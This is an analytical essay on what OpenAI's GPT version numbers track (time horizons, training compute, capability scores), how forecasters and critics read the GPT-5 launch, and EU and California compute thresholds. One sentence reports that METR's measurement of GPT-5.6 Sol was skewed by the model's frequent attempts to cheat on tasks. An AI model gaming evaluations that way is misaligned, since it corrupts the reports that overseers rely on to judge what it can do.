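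Epoch found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so the ratios imply about 5.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 seconds for GPT-3.

GPT-5 was probably a smaller step than GPT-4, even though the time horizon grew by a similar multiple each time, because equal multiples of time aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Much of GPT-5's increase was therefore easy to achieve, because it fell between 5.5 and 30 minutes. If we ignore the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the time horizon grew about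 13-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 4.6-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This exaggerates the difference, because difficulty does rise slightly within that range.

Comparing the size of two leaps in capability requires a scale with equal units, like degrees of temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. If so, the claim that each whole version number is an equal step in capability has no exact meaning, and we can only check whether the steps look similar on the available measures.

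### The calendar explanation

The time horizon increased 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is 5.2 doublings in 33.5 months, or one every 6.5 months on average. It increased 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 4.6 doublings in 28.8 months, or one every 6.2 months. Extending the first rate to GPT-5's release date would have predicted a 22-fold increase, while assuming that each whole version number brings the same increase would have predicted 36-fold. The prediction from the date was slightly closer, but the difference is small compared with the measurement errors.

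The release date also explains why GPT-5 could be a major advance on GPT-4 but a minor one on the model released just before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the small apparent improvement to more frequent releases, not to a slowdown in AI. The scale from Ho and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that the best available models improve by about 0.55 units a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, so the expected gain at that rate was 0.17 units, and the actual gain was 0.14.

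ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, likewise saw no very large jump in 2025, even at GPT-5. The same post did find that progress was speeding up. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210.

### GPT-6 as a test

The first two steps took similar amounts of time, so we can't use them to tell whether the numbers follow capability or time. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 is more useful because OpenAI released the two models only 12.9 months apart.

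If a rise of one whole version number means a 25-fold to 36-fold increase in time horizon, GPT-6 should reach 57 to 82 hours. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 6.3 months, GPT-6 would reach only about 9 hours.

METR's latest results are in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the update, which says that recent models including GPT-6 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6's time horizon is about 18 times GPT-5's. The effective compute column below assumes a threefold gain per year and leaves out reasoning.

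| Step | Years | Doublings of raw compute | Doublings of effective compute | Doublings of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The time horizon is the most consistent of the four. A fixed yearly growth rate predicts GPT-6's time horizon poorly, but a faster recent rate does much better. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. At the new rate, GPT-6 should reach about 27 hours, about as close to 40 hours as the lower prediction from the version number. Allowing the rate to change makes the time-based explanation somewhat harder to test, for the same reason that effective compute is so hard to test, although ryan_greenblatt had noticed the speed-up a year before GPT-6 came out.

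The 40-hour figure is also uncertain. METR's previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. The new set includes longer tasks, but the estimate for GPT-6 could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

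Epoch's Capabilities Index provides a second check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 a score of 166. The index uses Ho and colleagues' method but different units. Converting between the scales using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which have scores on both, puts GPT-5 at about 148. GPT-6 is about 18 points ahead, or 0.8 times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though rounding alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. Ho and colleagues found that progress had roughly doubled in speed since early 2024. At that faster rate, the ratio expected from the elapsed time is 0.7, so this check doesn't favour either reading.

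Both checks compare GPT-6 with GPT-5, but most of the gain came before GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 162, and GPT-6 added only 4 points. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found the two models level on its general index at launch. They differed more on some practical tests, such as a computer-use test on which OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6. If version numbers followed capability, GPT-5.6 would have been called something like GPT-5.8.

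GPT-6 was years ahead of forecast on one unusual measure, the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated this at 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast by the same team, based on data up to April 2026, had a median of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A much larger pre-training run could explain the gap, since a model that can't reason in writing has to rely more on what its base model can do. The estimate is rough, though, because GPT-6 scored close to the test's ceiling.

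### Which reading fits best

Capability fits the whole numbers best. The time horizon rose by four to five doublings with each of the last three whole-number versions, and GPT-4.5 falls where its name suggests. Capability also matches how OpenAI seems to choose names, since the company was reportedly still undecided about the name GPT-6 a month before release. Time fits nearly as well if we use the current rate of progress. Effective compute could fit just as well, but only OpenAI could show that. None of the three explains the smaller steps well, such as the one from 5.6 to 6.

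A slowdown in capability growth would make it easier to tell whether version numbers follow capability or time. *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Suppose time horizons go back to doubling every seven months. If OpenAI follows the calendar and releases GPT-7 about a year after GPT-6, the new model's time horizon will be only about three times as long. If OpenAI waits for another 25-fold increase in time horizon, GPT-7 will arrive about 2.7 years after GPT-6.

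To test whether the numbers follow effective compute, a lab could train several models of increasing size with GPT-4's original methods and data, then work out how much compute that recipe would need to match GPT-5. This would replace the assumed yearly rate with a measured one. Only OpenAI definitely has the recipe.

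## What version numbers led people to expect

In March 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model "kind of sucks" compared with what the company would eventually build. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*).

That prediction was about ability, and it was roughly right by Epoch AI's comparison of time horizons. But anyone who believed the hundredfold convention would also have taken an equal step to mean another hundredfold increase in training compute, which didn't happen.

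Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described models by school level instead. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that she spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth's engineering school in June 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and expected PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half.

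When GPT-5 came out 14 months later, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, according to *GPT 5*, a post by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of large language models. Murati had compared GPT-3 to a toddler. The promised step to a doctorate was also smaller on Altman's scale, because it started from college instead of high school.

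OpenAI's executives were sometimes more careful. In mid-2024 Altman expected a big improvement but also said "We don't know yet", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*. In February 2025 Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen whether GPT-5 would struggle to meet such high expectations. Chen didn't think so, because OpenAI could now scale up reasoning as well as pre-training.

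Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's supercomputers, encouraged people to think about size. At its developer conference in May 2024, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the supercomputers for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a shark and an orca, and the newest one to a whale. Scott was describing a supercomputer, but many people took the whale to be GPT-5. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's training began that same month, so OpenAI may well have used the new machine to train GPT-4.5.

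### GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 as units

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter, which lists 31,810 signatures, asked for a "public and verifiable" pause but didn't define "more powerful".

If "more powerful than GPT-4" meant more training compute, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked compliance, because the company had kept GPT-4's compute secret. Even now, Epoch's 90% range for that figure spans a factor of five. If the phrase meant greater ability, a lab would have learned that it had broken the pause only after training and testing the model. The two readings could also differ on whether a model was allowed. Claude 3 Opus used an estimated 1.6e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4, so a compute-based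 pause would have allowed it however capable it was.

Forecasters even used the names of models that didn't exist yet as units of compute or cost. One online forecast from 2024 assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 GPUs and GPT-6 about 2.5 million. In the spring of 2025, another forecaster multiplied GPT-4's training compute by 100 for each new generation, which put GPT-6 at 2e29 FLOP, and estimated that a cluster able to train it in four months would cost about $360 billion. Benjamin Todd, who defines a generation as 500 times more effective compute, expected GPT-6's training run to cost $6 billion in 2028 and GPT-7's $130 billion in 2031.

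The $360 billion and $6 billion figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is the price of a cluster and the second is the cost of a single run. If the cluster lasts three years, using it for four months costs about $40 billion. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Todd uses effective compute instead of raw compute.

Both forecasts were far too high for the model that OpenAI named GPT-6, which came out in September 2026. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, probably with around 8e26 FLOP, which is 1/250 of 2e29. At an assumed $3.20 per GPU-hour, using that cluster for 90 days would cost about $700 million. The forecasts may still be reasonable for a future 2e29 FLOP run, whatever that model is called.

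Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus seem to have separated the name from the compute by late 2025. The page for Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) also shows forecasts for two related questions. One put the release of GPT-6 in March 2027, with a range from late September 2026 to December 2027. The other put the first model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is what the rule requires of GPT-6, in May 2029. That is more than two years later. (OpenAI released GPT-6 about three weeks before the start of the range, although only 16 people had made a forecast.)

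Some prediction markets depended on the name by design. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 6?* counted any product explicitly named GPT-5 or recognised as the successor to GPT-4, but not a model labelled GPT-4.5. OpenAI could therefore have settled the market by renaming an existing model.

### The August 2025 launch

In the weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI both lowered and raised expectations. The company said it wanted to "set accurate expectations", according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It warned that it wouldn't release a model as good at mathematics as its experimental one, which had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for many months. But just before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film, which got almost six million views. On launch day he still linked staying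 at the frontier to continued scaling, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025).

Much of the early reaction was disappointment. On 9 August, two days after the launch, Marcus wrote that many people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, but that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, then a month old. He concluded that "Pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). On 11 August, The Conversation published *GPT 5*, an article on whether AI had just plateaued.

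The most prominent version came a day later in The New Yorker, where the computer scientist Cal Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. Newport wrote in his own summary, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, that many people had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. He told NPR that a transformative technology was "what we had been promised ever since GPT-4", according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*.

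Newport's article also shows how loosely people remembered the earlier steps. It describes GPT-3 as ten times larger than GPT-2, but GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters.

Prediction markets reacted faster than the commentators. According to Marcus, the odds on Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The rules, given in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, defined "best" narrowly, as the highest score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon on 31 August with "style control" off. Chatbot Arena ranks models by blind votes, and style control corrects for the length and formatting of answers. Traders could therefore have sold OpenAI while believing that GPT-5 was the best model for most work, and the price didn't directly measure whether scaling still worked.

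### How forecasters changed their timelines

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive changed much less than the market did. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who wrote another post called *GPT 5*, had predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford called the model "very on-trend" and kept his median date for AGI at 2033. But he thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the idea, popular after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, that reinforcement learning would bring extremely fast progress in 2025.

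ryan_greenblatt did lengthen a forecast. The probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 went from about 25% to 15%, and the probability of this by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The post's title mentions GPT-5, but a reply in the comments at Redwood Research, apparently from the author, explains that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release was just an occasion to write it up.

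Both forecasters compared GPT-5 with a trend line rather than with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which may be why the launch changed their views so little. Opinion in the wider field changed more. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AGI timelines becoming much shorter in late 2024 and early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then longer than before in the second half of 2025. GPT-5 came out during the second shift but wasn't its only cause.

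By mid-2026, expectations had shifted back toward faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reports slightly shorter timelines than before. ryan_greenblatt had predicted in a post that time horizons would double about every 170 days. At that pace, the best models would have had time horizons of about 11 hours by the release of GPT-6, well below the roughly 40 hours that METR's results suggest. Even if the true figure is half that, progress was faster than predicted.

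### From "GPT-5 disappointed" to "scaling has stopped"

The claim that GPT-5 showed the end of scaling depends on a chain of reasoning that people rarely wrote out in full.

| Step in the argument | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A full version number means 100 times more training compute | No | GPT-5 probably used about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5 was only slightly better | Only against recent models | It was far ahead of GPT-4 but only slightly ahead of o3 |
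| So a huge increase in compute no longer helps much | Doesn't follow | OpenAI hadn't made a huge increase |

The main mistake was the assumption about compute. If OpenAI had used 2.1e27 FLOP to train GPT-5 and got the same model, that would have been strong evidence of diminishing returns. But it used about a fortieth of that, so GPT-5's results provide almost no evidence of what a hundredfold increase would have achieved.

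Some people made a better argument, which doesn't depend on this assumption. They asked why OpenAI hadn't trained a much larger model after two years and billions of dollars, and suspected that it had tried and found the results weren't worth it. ryan_greenblatt took the lack of a much better base model as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pre-training than from reinforcement learning. Newport also relied less on GPT-5's size than on Orion, the large run that became GPT-4.5. He cited The Information's report that Orion improved far less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

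This argument deserves more weight, because GPT-4.5 was a much larger run. But it probably used ten times GPT-4's compute, while GPT-4 used 67 times GPT-3's, so a smaller gain was to be expected. OpenAI's choice also shows only that reinforcement learning was the better use of its next chips in early 2025. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as arguing that pre-training was on hold until returns from reasoning became just as slow. On this view, companies would then go back to larger pre-training runs.

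OpenAI did return to large pre-training runs. Josh You of Epoch had told the publication Transformer not to expect a new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. GPT-6's run probably used between 4e26 and 1.6e27 FLOP, so it came close to that size or passed it a few months earlier than he had estimated.

Capabilities also kept improving. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, though the public saw it as "a massive flop". Wiblin dates the change of mood to around December 2025, when many programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects on its own. Andrej Karpathy, who had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October, wrote in December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for the improvement than more data, compute and reinforcement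 learning.

The sceptics' economic forecasts did badly too. Marcus told Newport that generative AI was a $50 billion market, or perhaps $100 billion. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the industry's revenue was already above $50 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for an annual rate of over $200 billion by December.

None of this shows that pre-training alone is enough, which was the claim Marcus attacked most directly. The 2026 models combine larger pre-training runs with much more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't separate their effects. GPT-6 scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, though its pre-training run was probably much larger. The evidence since August 2025 strongly contradicts the claim that progress had stalled, but it is mixed on how much each tenfold increase in pre-training compute still improves models.

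### The same model under another name

Some commentators thought that the name GPT-5 caused much of the disappointment. If OpenAI had released the same system as an update to GPT-4o, along with a new reasoning model and a router, few people would have expected a revolution. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have given the name to o1, its first reasoning model, because o1 came closest to being as big a change as GPT-3 or GPT-4. He mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered using the name for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 at different times.

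On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, o1 was about 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the model released in August 2025 would have added only the remaining 35%, and a name like GPT-5.5 would have seemed about right for it. However, o1's training compute alone gave little reason for a whole new number.

Marcus gives the best support for this argument, though he would have disliked the model under any name. He expected little from scaling, but he had still treated the number as a signal of quality. He wrote that his worst prediction had been that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for "something truly remarkable".

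A different name wouldn't have prevented every complaint. Users objected that the router sent questions to the wrong model, and more than 4,000 signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed. They wanted a product they liked, and the number had little to do with it. (ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the petition represented a tiny share of them.)

Frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also made the jump look smaller. John Licato, who runs an AI lab at the University of South Florida, says in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that researchers keep making minor changes until there are enough to "call it a major release". On the same capability scale, GPT-5's gain over o3 was 13% of its gain over GPT-4. Marcus compared GPT-5 with a model released the month before, but he compared GPT-4 with a model almost three years older than it.

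GPT-4 also followed an intermediate release, ChatGPT, which was based on GPT-3.5 and came out three and a half months earlier, and GPT-4 still impressed people. But users then had only one widely used intermediate model to compare it with, while they could compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

How much improvement people saw also depended on whether they paid. Subscribers may already have been using o3, which would have made GPT-5 a smaller step for them. Wildeford estimates that 98% of users paid nothing, and most of those were probably used to GPT-4o, so GPT-5 could have been a large improvement for them. But at launch the free version apparently didn't use extended reasoning, so they missed some of what made GPT-5 better.

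### Whether labels change people's judgement

Consumer researchers have found that numbers in product names affect what people choose. In a series of experiments reported in 2010, Gunasti and Ross found that some buyers follow a rule of "the higher, the better", especially those less inclined to think hard about a decision. Their work covered ordinary consumer products, so it supports the idea that a "5" raises expectations but can't show how much the number changed anyone's opinion of GPT-5.

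No published experiment appears to have shown people identical AI answers under different version numbers. Researchers could easily run one by telling a random half of participants that an answer came from GPT-5 and the other half that the same answer came from GPT-4.6, then asking both groups whether it met their expectations. If about half would normally say yes, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people per group.

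The closest evidence comes from tests that hide the models' names. In Karpathy's poll, GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 in four of five rounds. But in Chatbot Arena's blind votes, GPT-5 took a slight lead over Google's Gemini at launch, according to Wildeford, while people who knew they were using GPT-5 complained about it. That fits the idea that the name hurt GPT-5, but the voters and the critics were different people with different questions. Wildeford also doubts that typical voters can tell a good model from a great one.

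### Laws that count FLOP

The 2023 open letter used a product name as its limit, but lawmakers have used amounts of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On the compute scale where GPT-4 is 4.0, the European threshold is at 3.8 and the Californian one at 4.3.

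The table compares the thresholds with the estimates from earlier sections. It isn't a list of legal obligations, since several of these models came out before the laws took effect.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1e24 | Probably not | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2e26 | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-5 | 5e25 | Yes | Probably not |
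| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 | 8e26 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4.5 is probably above California's compute threshold and GPT-5 is probably below it, despite its higher version number. The comparison between Llama models is more certain because Meta published the inputs needed to calculate their compute. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the European threshold, while Llama 4 Scout used less than half of it. Scout's total under the law could be higher, since Meta used its much larger Behemoth model to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

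Both laws count training that happens after pre-training. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains how to read the threshold, includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generates the synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

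A small update can therefore cross a regulatory threshold that the last whole-number release didn't. If GPT-5 used 5e25 FLOP, another 5e25 of reinforcement learning on the same base model would bring the total to California's threshold. Under the hundredfold rule, that doubling would raise the version number by only 0.15, so OpenAI might have crossed the threshold with a model called GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, without new pre-training.

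Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Adding a third to training compute corresponds to about 0.06 of a version number.

Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a model near a legal compute threshold has crossed it. Epoch's rough ceiling for GPT-5 is 1e26 FLOP, the same as California's threshold, and the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute based on its test scores would put that model below the threshold. The laws rely on developers' own records, and the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the Act's threshold or the company knows that it will.
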